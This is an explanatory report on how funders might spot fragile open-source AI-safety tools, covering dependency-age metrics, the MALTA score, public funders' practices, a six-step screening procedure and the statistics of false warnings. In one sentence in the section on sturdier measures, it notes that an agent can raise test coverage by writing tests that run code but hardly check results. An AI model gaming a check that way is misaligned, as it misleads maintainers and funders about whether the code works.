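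Maintainers can also misjudge whether code is AI-generated. Some in Vanderose's study rejected work only because they felt the code looked generated, so they may have rejected some that people had written. Written disclosures are easier to count. The Linux kernel asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool, so an analyst can count the declared contributions and treat the total as a minimum for AI-assisted work.

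For a funder, though, whether someone exercised judgement matters more than whether an agent wrote the code. A contributor who checks generated code line by line and can explain it is more useful to a project than one who writes careless code by hand.

### Why a dead dependency looks up to date

Dependency age goes wrong for an older reason, which agents make more dangerous. Libyears, a measure that CHAOSS has adopted, takes each package that a project uses and subtracts the release date of the installed version from that of the latest version. The differences, in years, add up to the project's total. For example, an invented interpretability library might have three dependencies:

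| Dependency | Installed version released | Latest version released | Libyears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model loader | January 2025 | July 2026 | 1.5 |
| Plotting package | April 2026 | July 2026 | 0.25 |
| Abandoned maths package | March 2021 | March 2021 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.75 |

The abandoned package adds nothing for as long as it stays abandoned, because there is no newer version to compare it with. If an attacker gained control of it and published a new version in September 2026, its contribution would jump to 5.5 years and the total to 7.25. That jump would be the first visible warning after years of neglect, and a team that tried to reduce the number would install the hostile version.

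Nesbitt also objects that the total depends on how many dependencies a project has, so a JavaScript project will usually score about ten times as high as a Java project that does the same job, and that it gives a tiny formatting helper the same weight as a package that encrypts network traffic. He thinks calendar time was never a good measure of risk, because an old version becomes a problem when someone discovers a vulnerability in it, another package drops support for it, or its maintainer disappears. Researchers who keep an old version of a library so they can repeat an experiment have another reason to ignore the total.

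Panter and Eisty built their scoring system, MALTA, to deal with the same problem in version lag, a related measure that compares version numbers instead of dates. A package at version 2.0 is 0.3 behind if the original developers have reached 2.3, but its lag is zero if they abandoned the project at 2.0. Panter and Eisty distinguish resolvable lag, which an update can close, from terminal lag, which no update will ever close.

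MALTA adds evidence about whether anyone still maintains the package. It gives a weight of 0.55 to development activity, 0.35 to how maintainers handle pull requests, and 0.10 to popularity and archive status. The activity part is

activity = min(1, recent commit rate / earlier commit rate) × e^(−d/180),

where d is the number of days since the last substantive commit. A package that has halved its commit rate and last changed 90 days ago scores 0.5 × 0.61, or about 0.30.

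Of 11,047 Debian packages, 9,918 looked low-risk by version lag alone. MALTA rated 6,167 of these (62 percent) as high-risk, and their median time since the last commit was 1,067 days. It rated only 44 of the 249 packages with a large version lag (18 percent) as high-risk, because a large lag usually means the original developers are still publishing new versions.

The 62 percent figure probably overestimates abandonment. Panter and Eisty found no commit history before the evaluation date for 3,056 packages and assigned each a lag of 3,652 days, or ten years. The median lag among the 5,227 low-lag packages in the worst category is exactly 3,652 days, so about half of them may be there because of missing records. MALTA also rated 55 percent of all unarchived packages as high-risk, and some small packages are simply finished.

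MALTA's combined score did worse than its activity part alone on both tests. Its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for activity alone, for separating active packages from declining ones. For identifying archived packages, with archive status left out, it was 0.69, compared with 0.74. Someone checking a tool's dependencies could therefore learn most of what MALTA offers from the date of each one's last substantive commit and whether its owner has archived it. The activity calculation leaves out trivial changes such as documentation edits, but it doesn't check whether a person made the rest, so automated commits could keep an abandoned package's score high.

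### Deliberate gaming

These distortions can all occur without cheating, but cheating has also become easier. Sellers offer GitHub stars in bulk, which is another reason to follow Foster's advice and give stars little weight. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) suspects that many people now use AI to find projects and submit fixes so that their profiles impress employers. He is describing what he sees as a maintainer and has not measured how common this is. These people are trying to improve their own record, but their pull requests also add to the project's contributor count.

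Curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, is a clearer case of money distorting a count. The project closed it at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. Invented reports had largely stopped by April. Ending the payments may not have been the only reason, because AI tools for finding faults were improving over the same months.

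Health metrics would be easy to game if grants depended on them. One developer could divide 100 commits equally between a personal account and four agents' accounts. It would then take three accounts to reach half of the commits, so the absence factor would be 3 even though the project has only one person.

A funder that rescues fragile tools gives maintainers a reason to make their projects look weaker, by leaving issues unanswered or committing a colleague's work under one name. Most maintainers of research software would not bother for a small grant, and an honest conversation would expose many attempts. But a published formula with a fixed threshold would reward making a project look weaker or healthier, depending on which side of the threshold receives funding.

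### Measures that hold up better

Nesbitt expects metrics based on the software itself, or on asking people, to stay useful longer than counts of events. He names test coverage (the share of a project's code that its tests run), the list of packages a project depends on, and surveys of maintainers.

Test coverage is a weaker metric for alignment tools than he suggests. An agent can raise it by writing tests that run the code but hardly check the results, and interpretability libraries need correct results above all. TransformerLens 3.0 compares its output with the original model's, and a test like that is much harder to pass by accident. Surveys are useful because a maintainer can report exhaustion or a plan to leave, but the answers may change if a grant depends on them. Agents don't affect runway figures as long as the funder gets them from bank balances and contracts.

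CHAOSS has a working group on AI in open source. In *AI alignment for Open Source*, Irwin proposed a discussion session for the group at the FOSDEM conference. "Alignment" in that title refers to whether AI suits the values of open-source communities, so it has little to do with alignment research. The group has collected examples of projects' rules on AI contributions, according to RedMonk, an industry analyst firm. But no post listed on the CHAOSS blog, the latest dated 19 February 2026, announces revised metric definitions. In May Nesbitt still found that the released metrics could not separate events that reflect a person's judgement from events an agent produces, so analysts have to make their own corrections.

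For a small tool, the best way to correct for misleading metrics is to read a sample of recent merged changes. A reviewer who asked why a change was needed, or requested a different approach, was clearly paying attention. CHAOSS's measure of self-merging is a poor substitute, because a sole maintainer's careful review of an agent's code looks like a self-merge if the agent uses the maintainer's credentials and like a two-person review if it has its own account. Rejected changes are less useful to read because a rejection without explanation may still be good judgement. Vanderose found that maintainers gave no reason for closing or labelling most slop.

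### Agents that keep a small tool alive

Agents can also help a tool that would otherwise stall. Larson, for example, plans to have Claude draft TransformerLens adapters. Help Net Security's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026) reports that Google's CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025. Vercel, a web software company, turned to agents when its AI SDK project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. The agents reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them, and a person decides whether to merge.

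Small projects seem able to manage a large volume of agent-written code. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes teams that ran dozens of agent pull requests with one person reviewing throughout. Working this way could let a maintainer with a few hours a week keep up with new models. The underlying study did not measure how many of the changes later had to be reverted or fixed.

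Agent pull requests most often added features when one person did the reviewing, and most often made fixes when several people took part. A sole maintainer who uses agents may therefore accumulate code faster than anyone else learns it. If that maintainer leaves, a successor will have more code to take over, and will still need publishing rights and an understanding of the research. An absence factor of 1 is still an accurate warning for such a tool, even if its repository looks busy.

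## How could a funder screen a set of safety tools for fragility?

A funder that watches forty tools but can fund only a few must decide which maintainers to call first. Public funders of open-source software, who have made similar choices for several years, pick projects mainly by talking to people. They use health metrics mostly to find out afterwards what their money achieved.

### How public funders choose and monitor projects

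Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has published unusually detailed accounts of its methods. Domenech Burin, a data scientist there, reports in *Building a Method* (2026) that the agency's main programme, the Sovereign Tech Fund, has put €39 million into more than 110 projects since 2022.

The Sovereign Tech Agency judges applications by prevalence, relevance, vulnerability, public interest, the planned work and the applicants' expertise. Its page for applicants, *Sovereign Tech Fund*, defines a technology as vulnerable if important work on it lacks money or can't go ahead for other structural reasons. Applicants answer in their own words, for example by naming underfunded areas and the resulting risks. The criteria set no threshold for any health metric.

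In the Sovereign Tech Fund's pilot round, staff spoke to open-source communities, read existing research and consulted five outside experts. They cut a list of more than 50 projects to nine, and each received around €200,000 for six months. Evaluators then interviewed six of the nine. The fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase* (2023) concluded that uniform metrics could not measure success across such different projects. For example, a phone maker may download curl once and install it on every phone it sells, so an estimate of users based on download counts could be off by billions.

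The fund now combines this scouting with open applications. Lührsen, Heimstädt and Gegenhuber (2025), in *Organizing Public Support for Open Digital Infrastructure*, drew on 38 interviews with agency staff, funded projects and outside experts. They point out that applications may favour projects with good contacts and time for communication. Scouting can reach less visible projects, but it takes more work and can reflect the scouts' biases.

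The agency uses health metrics once it has chosen a project. Based on the purpose of the contract, staff write a question whose answer would show whether the work succeeded, then pick CHAOSS metrics they could use to answer it. The contract with curl paid for clearing a backlog of 122 known bugs, so the agency looks at closed issues and the median time to resolve them. For Fortran, where the aim was a more useful package registry, it looks at time to first response. Analysts chart each metric before, during and after the funding, and maintainers help interpret the charts.

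The agency plans to start collecting metrics when a project applies, which would bring it closer to screening. Most of its data comes from ecosyste.ms. Domenech Burin warns that such data sources can depend on a single, poorly funded maintainer, so the service a funder uses for screening may also be fragile.

The best estimate of what the money achieved comes from a separate study, Domenech Burin (2026), in *Measuring the Invisible*, which covers 12 repositories from four pilot projects. For each repository, a statistical model used 62 similar unfunded repositories to estimate what would have happened without the grant. Funded repositories had about 144 percent more commits, 176 percent more merged pull requests and 249 percent more new issues than the model predicted. The uncertainty ranges were wide, and Domenech Burin treats the figures as showing only the effect's direction. The study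 found no clear effect on closed issues, releases or the number of contributors.

The contributor result matters most for a tool that depends on one person. The funding appears to have helped existing developers do more without bringing in anyone who could replace them. Twelve repositories are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but a funder shouldn't assume that a grant will attract a successor. Osborne and colleagues also cite studies in which small donations shortened maintainers' response times. A grant can therefore improve a tool's starter metrics without making the tool less fragile.

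The US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme *Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems* (POSE) instead pays for new organisations that will manage a project after the research grant ends. In its 2022 call, NSF stated that it did not intend POSE to fund the development of research tools. According to GrantExec's *Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems*, the 2024 call offered up to $300,000 for a year of planning and up to $1.5 million for two years of building the organisation. Applicants for the larger sum had to propose measures of sustainability. NSF has since replaced that call, so the current terms may differ.

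POSE also relies on interviews. In a forum thread called *US NSF Pathways to Enable Open-Source Ecosystems*, someone who worked with an earlier recipient says that NSF asked each team to interview 100 users, potential users and other relevant people to find support from outside NSF. The same person found little discussion of software design in the weekly sessions. An interpretability library could use POSE to set up a governing body, but it would need another source of money for upkeep.

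Ecosyste.ms names the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which has made grants for scientific software, as a user, but that doesn't show how much dependency counts influence the initiative's grants.

European programmes are moving towards combining numbers with interviews. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the consortium NGI Commons began with a purely quantitative survey of publicly funded projects, then added interviews after experts tested it. The European Commission's *Monitoring framework for open source* (2026) includes a planned measure of the share of listed critical dependencies that receive maintenance support. An AI safety funder could easily copy this measure, since it requires only a list of tools and a record of who supports them.

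### What AI safety funders have published

Manifund has written the most relevant accounts of how money reaches alignment tools. In 2025 it advised its regrantors to judge people more than projects. It wanted regrantors with good taste who would ideally spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. It also said it could get money into a recipient's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommended a grant.

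Manifund's 2026 appeal for donations reviews some early grants that turned out well. In July 2023, two regrantors gave Neuronpedia its first funding, $2,500, and gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who used it to release SAELens, among other projects. Manifund describes its approach as "hits-based", meaning that a few large successes can justify the whole programme.

Neither account mentions project health metrics. Other AI safety funders may use them without saying so, since public grant databases seldom include the reasons for a decision. Manifund's method also has a different purpose from a fragility screen. Its regrantors try to find projects like Neuronpedia before they succeed, whereas a fragility screen has to find tools that researchers already use and whose engineer is about to leave.

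### A screening procedure

No funder has tested the procedure that follows. It combines their practices with the evidence on individual metrics. It has six steps.

A funder could start by listing the tools in use. It could collect the packages imported by code released with the past year's alignment papers, add the tools taught on courses such as ARENA, and ask a dozen research groups which tools they would miss if they were gone. Asking the groups matters because public dependency data leaves out websites such as Neuronpedia and the packages used in companies' private code.

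**2. Rank the tools by how much harm their loss would do.** The number of downstream dependents is a reasonable start. The funder should then ask users whether a maintained alternative exists, how long switching would take, and whether the two tools' results would be comparable. On this test tuned-lens would rank far below TransformerLens. Sorting tools into high, medium and low is precise enough, and the funder can drop the lowest group.

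**3. A few metrics can serve as a first filter.** TODO Group reports that researchers have counted 107 concerns about the health of open-source projects, too many to check for forty tools. A first pass needs only the top two contributors' shares of the work, how long the funding will last and, for new projects, how steady the commits are.

The threshold for runway should depend on how quickly the funder can act. A Manifund regrantor can pay within days, so six months' warning is just enough, since preparing a successor at TransformerLens took about that long. The Sovereign Tech Fund estimates that a contract starts about six months after an application, and in 2025 it warned that budget delays could add several more months. A tool that depends on funding this slow needs at least a year's warning.

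A funder could reasonably flag any tool where one person did more than half of the past year's work, nobody else did as much as a fifth, and committed funding runs out within the warning time. The funder has to ask every maintainer when the funding ends, and should also flag any tool whose maintainer doesn't reply.

**4. Interview the maintainers of flagged tools.** The most useful questions are about facts that a repository can't show:

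- Do you expect to be maintaining this in a year?
- Who else could publish a release tomorrow, and do they have the passwords?
- Which part of the code does nobody else understand?
- What would you stop doing first if you had less time?

Domenech Burin notes that projects may hear a question about long-term health as a demand to justify their past work. Agency staff therefore have to say explicitly that they are evaluating the funding programme, not the project. An AI safety funder could do the same, and could ask someone with no say over grants to run the interviews. A short conversation with two or three users would help check what the maintainer says.

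**5. Choose a response.** Three responses fit different kinds of trouble. **Bridge money** suits a tool whose maintainer wants to continue but whose next funding is late, as when Nanda paid for two months at TransformerLens. Small, fast donors are better placed to provide it than the Sovereign Tech Fund, which has a €50,000 minimum and a long process.

**A second maintainer** suits a tool that has enough funding but only one person who knows how to maintain it. One project in the German pilot spent its grant on junior developers while its senior members continued as volunteers. A half-time trainee would cost €19,500 for six months at the Sovereign Tech Agency's highest fellowship rate of €6,500 a month. Funding alone doesn't seem to attract new contributors, so the grant agreement should list the trainee's tasks, including publishing a release without help.

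**A planned wind-down** suits a tool that has lost its users or has a better successor. The OpenJS Foundation, which looks after JavaScript projects, used part of its German contract to list its infrastructure so that it could move inactive projects to Emeritus status. For a research tool, a wind-down could mean a final release with pinned dependencies, a front-page notice pointing to an alternative, and an archive that lets people rerun old experiments. This may be the cheapest response, and users learn that maintenance has ended instead of having to guess.

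Money can also harm a project. Fast Wonder warns that it can introduce tension, for example between paid contributors and volunteers. If a maintainer mainly needs someone to share decisions, a grant for more features will add to their workload.

**6. Review.** The funder should repeat the filter every six months, because a rescue takes about that long, and record each warning, the reason for it, the decision and the outcome. The list should include the end dates of the funder's own grants, since a rescued project can still fail when the rescue money runs out. One project told Lührsen and colleagues that it would need to find €300,000 a year once its German funding ended.

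A large car maker worked out a similar division of labour with researchers in 2024. According to TODO Group, people would inspect each new dependency with a checklist, while automated tools would monitor the many already in use and flag risky ones for a closer look. The company was protecting its own products, so it could replace a weak project instead of helping it.

### What the filter would catch among forty tools

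Suppose 8 of the 40 tools on a funder's list will fail within a year if nobody intervenes. A filter that flags 70 percent of failing tools and 25 percent of sound ones would flag, on average, 5.6 of the 8 failing tools and 8 of the 32 sound ones. The funder would get about 14 warnings, 41 percent of them correct, and would miss two or three failures.

Eight failures is a plausible number. Among the robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied, about 30 percent were still active after five years, which corresponds to losing roughly one in five each year. A list of well-established libraries would probably lose fewer. If r is the share of tools that will fail, the share of warnings that are true is

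0.7r / (0.7r + 0.25(1 − r)).

The table applies the same filter to forty tools with different failure rates.

| Tools that will fail | Tools flagged | True warnings | Share of warnings that are true | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 11.8 | 2.8 | 24% | 1.2 |
| 8 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 12 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 55% | 3.6 |

The number of flagged tools barely changes with the number that will fail, because most of the tools are sound and the filter flags a quarter of those anyway. A funder who receives 12 warnings can't tell whether to expect two failures or eight. Warnings are much less reliable when failures are rare, giving a funder little more than a reason to ask questions.

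The 70 and 75 percent rates are also optimistic. The best published forecast with a comparable purpose, by Xiao and colleagues, correctly identified about 77 percent of the projects that stopped but only 52 percent of those that lasted. At those rates, a funder would flag about 22 of the forty tools, and only 29 percent of those flags would be correct. The forecast covered new projects over two years, so its accuracy for established tools might be higher or lower.

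The funder should use the filter only to choose whom to interview. A false warning does little harm if it just leads to a conversation, but if the funder funded every flagged tool, eight of the 14 payments would go to tools that would have survived anyway.

### Why the filter is hard to validate

Suppose that after one year the filter has caught six of the eight tools that failed, or 75 percent. With so few failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 35 to 97 percent. If the true rate were 35 percent, the filter would catch six or more of eight failures about one time in forty, and if it were 97 percent, it would catch six or fewer about as rarely.

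The lower limit is no better than guessing, since a funder who picked 14 of the forty tools at random would also catch 35 percent of the failures on average. Catching six would be good evidence that the filter was better than a random pick, though it wouldn't show how much better. Catching five would be weaker evidence, because a random pick of 14 does at least that well about one time in twelve. To measure a 70 percent catch rate to within ten points, the funder would need around 80 failures, which would take ten years at eight a year. By then the tools and the way people maintain them would have changed.

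Acting on the warnings makes the problem worse. If the filter flags 14 tools, including six that would otherwise fail, and the funder saves four of the six, the record at the end of the year looks like this:

| | Nobody acts | Funder saves four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged tools that fail | 6 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Unflagged tools that fail | 2 of 26 | 2 of 26 |
| Share of failures the filter caught | 75% | 50% |
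| Share of warnings that came true | 43% | 14% |

The filter is equally good in both columns, but it looks much worse in the second because the rescues worked. A board that saw only the second column might cancel the programme for raising false alarms.

Researchers who evaluate grants face the same difficulty, because they can't observe what a funded project would have done without the money. Domenech Burin thinks the best comparison would be with projects that the Sovereign Tech Agency shortlisted but turned down for lack of funds. The study couldn't make this comparison because those projects had not agreed to let researchers use their data. An AI safety funder could ask for that agreement in its first questionnaire with little extra work.

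Choosing among equally deserving tools by lottery would give a cleaner comparison, but it would include very few tools. Domenech Burin thinks randomised experiments are unlikely at public agencies, which select projects based on institutional knowledge and limited budgets. A private funder has more freedom, though it may not want to choose by lottery whether to fund a library that hundreds of people use.

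A more practical method is to write down before each grant what would happen without it and how anyone would know. Inspect Evals did something like this in its 2025 appeal, which described the cuts it would have to make. Applicants have a motive to exaggerate, so the funder should also record its own forecast. The funder can then check whether the steps a rescue needs have happened, such as a second person publishing a release within six months. These checks show whether the help worked, even when it is too early to tell whether the warning was right.

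The funder also has to define failure before the year begins. A rule such as "no release and no reply to a serious bug report for six months" would catch tools whose maintenance stops altogether. It would miss a library that falls behind new models or produces wrong results, but a filter for lost maintainers is not designed to detect those problems.

### What screening costs maintainers

The people who answer a funder's questions are often the overworked people the funder wants to help. One participant in the German pilot called time sheets "definitely a pain". None of the pilot projects could charge their usual commercial rate, and some took 30 percent less, so each hour of paperwork cost them more in lost commercial income than the pilot's rate suggested.

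Most projects that Lührsen and colleagues interviewed nevertheless found the agency's reporting reasonable. They wrote progress reports at agreed milestones and a summary at the end, in whatever format suited them. But their contracts typically ran from €200,000 to €1 million, and the same reports would take up a much larger share of a $13,000 grant. For small sums, a half-hour call and a public note about what the money paid for should be enough.

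Pressure to look busy is harder to avoid. People from the projects in the same study stressed that outside metrics rarely capture the depth of their work, and the researchers warn that relying too rigidly on such metrics could shift projects' priorities. A maintainer who knows that a funder watches commits has a reason to put off a month of careful testing that produces few commits. The funder can reduce this pressure by calculating public metrics itself, without asking maintainers to report or improve them, and by telling each maintainer that it will discuss a low figure with them but never refuse funding because of it.

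Feng, Kimura and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing OSS Community Managers' Challenges in Contributor Retention*, note that existing dashboards mostly describe what has already happened, and that statistical models for predicting who will leave have stayed in research papers. They warn that another tool could add to community managers' work. A funder's screen should therefore require no effort from the projects it covers.

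A funder could publish its method and totals but share each tool's result only with that tool's maintainers and with other funders who might help. A published ranking of widely used tools with one tired maintainer would show attackers which projects they could infiltrate by offering help, as Jia Tan did with XZ Utils. It could also scare users away from a tool that needs only a small grant.

### Asking everyone directly

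The main alternative to a filter is to ask every maintainer, and some users, what is likely to go wrong. For forty tools, this may well be the better use of time. If each interview takes four hours, including preparation and notes, talking to the maintainers of all 14 flagged tools takes about 56 hours and finds five or six failures. Talking to the other 26 takes about 105 hours and finds two or three more, or roughly 44 hours for each extra failure. At $100 an hour, that is $4,400 to learn that a tool is in danger, a third of the cost of TransformerLens's bridge funding.

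The calculation assumes that an interview always reveals the problem. A maintainer may not know that their employer is about to cut the project, or may fear losing a grant and hide a plan to leave. Lührsen and colleagues warn that projects dependent on a funder may hesitate to raise concerns, which can make evaluations sound too positive. When money is on offer, some maintainers may instead exaggerate their difficulties.

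Funders also tend to ask people they know, as Nanda's grant to TransformerLens showed. Metrics can correct for a funder's limited contacts because they are calculated the same way for a famous repository as for one by a student who knows no regrantors, provided that the tool was on the first list.

For forty tools, the most sensible approach is to ask every maintainer whether they plan to stay, when their money runs out, and who else can publish a release. If each reply takes ten minutes, maintainers would spend less than seven hours in total. The funder can then check the answers against public metrics. For example, if a maintainer names two people who can take over and neither has made a commit in a year, the funder can ask about that.

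Filtering makes more sense for a longer list. A foundation that watched 400 tools with the same failure rate would need 1,600 hours to interview everyone, which is most of a person's working year. The filter would cut that to about 540 hours but miss 24 of the 80 failures. The foundation could spend some of the saved hours checking a random sample of the tools the filter cleared, to estimate how many failures it was missing.
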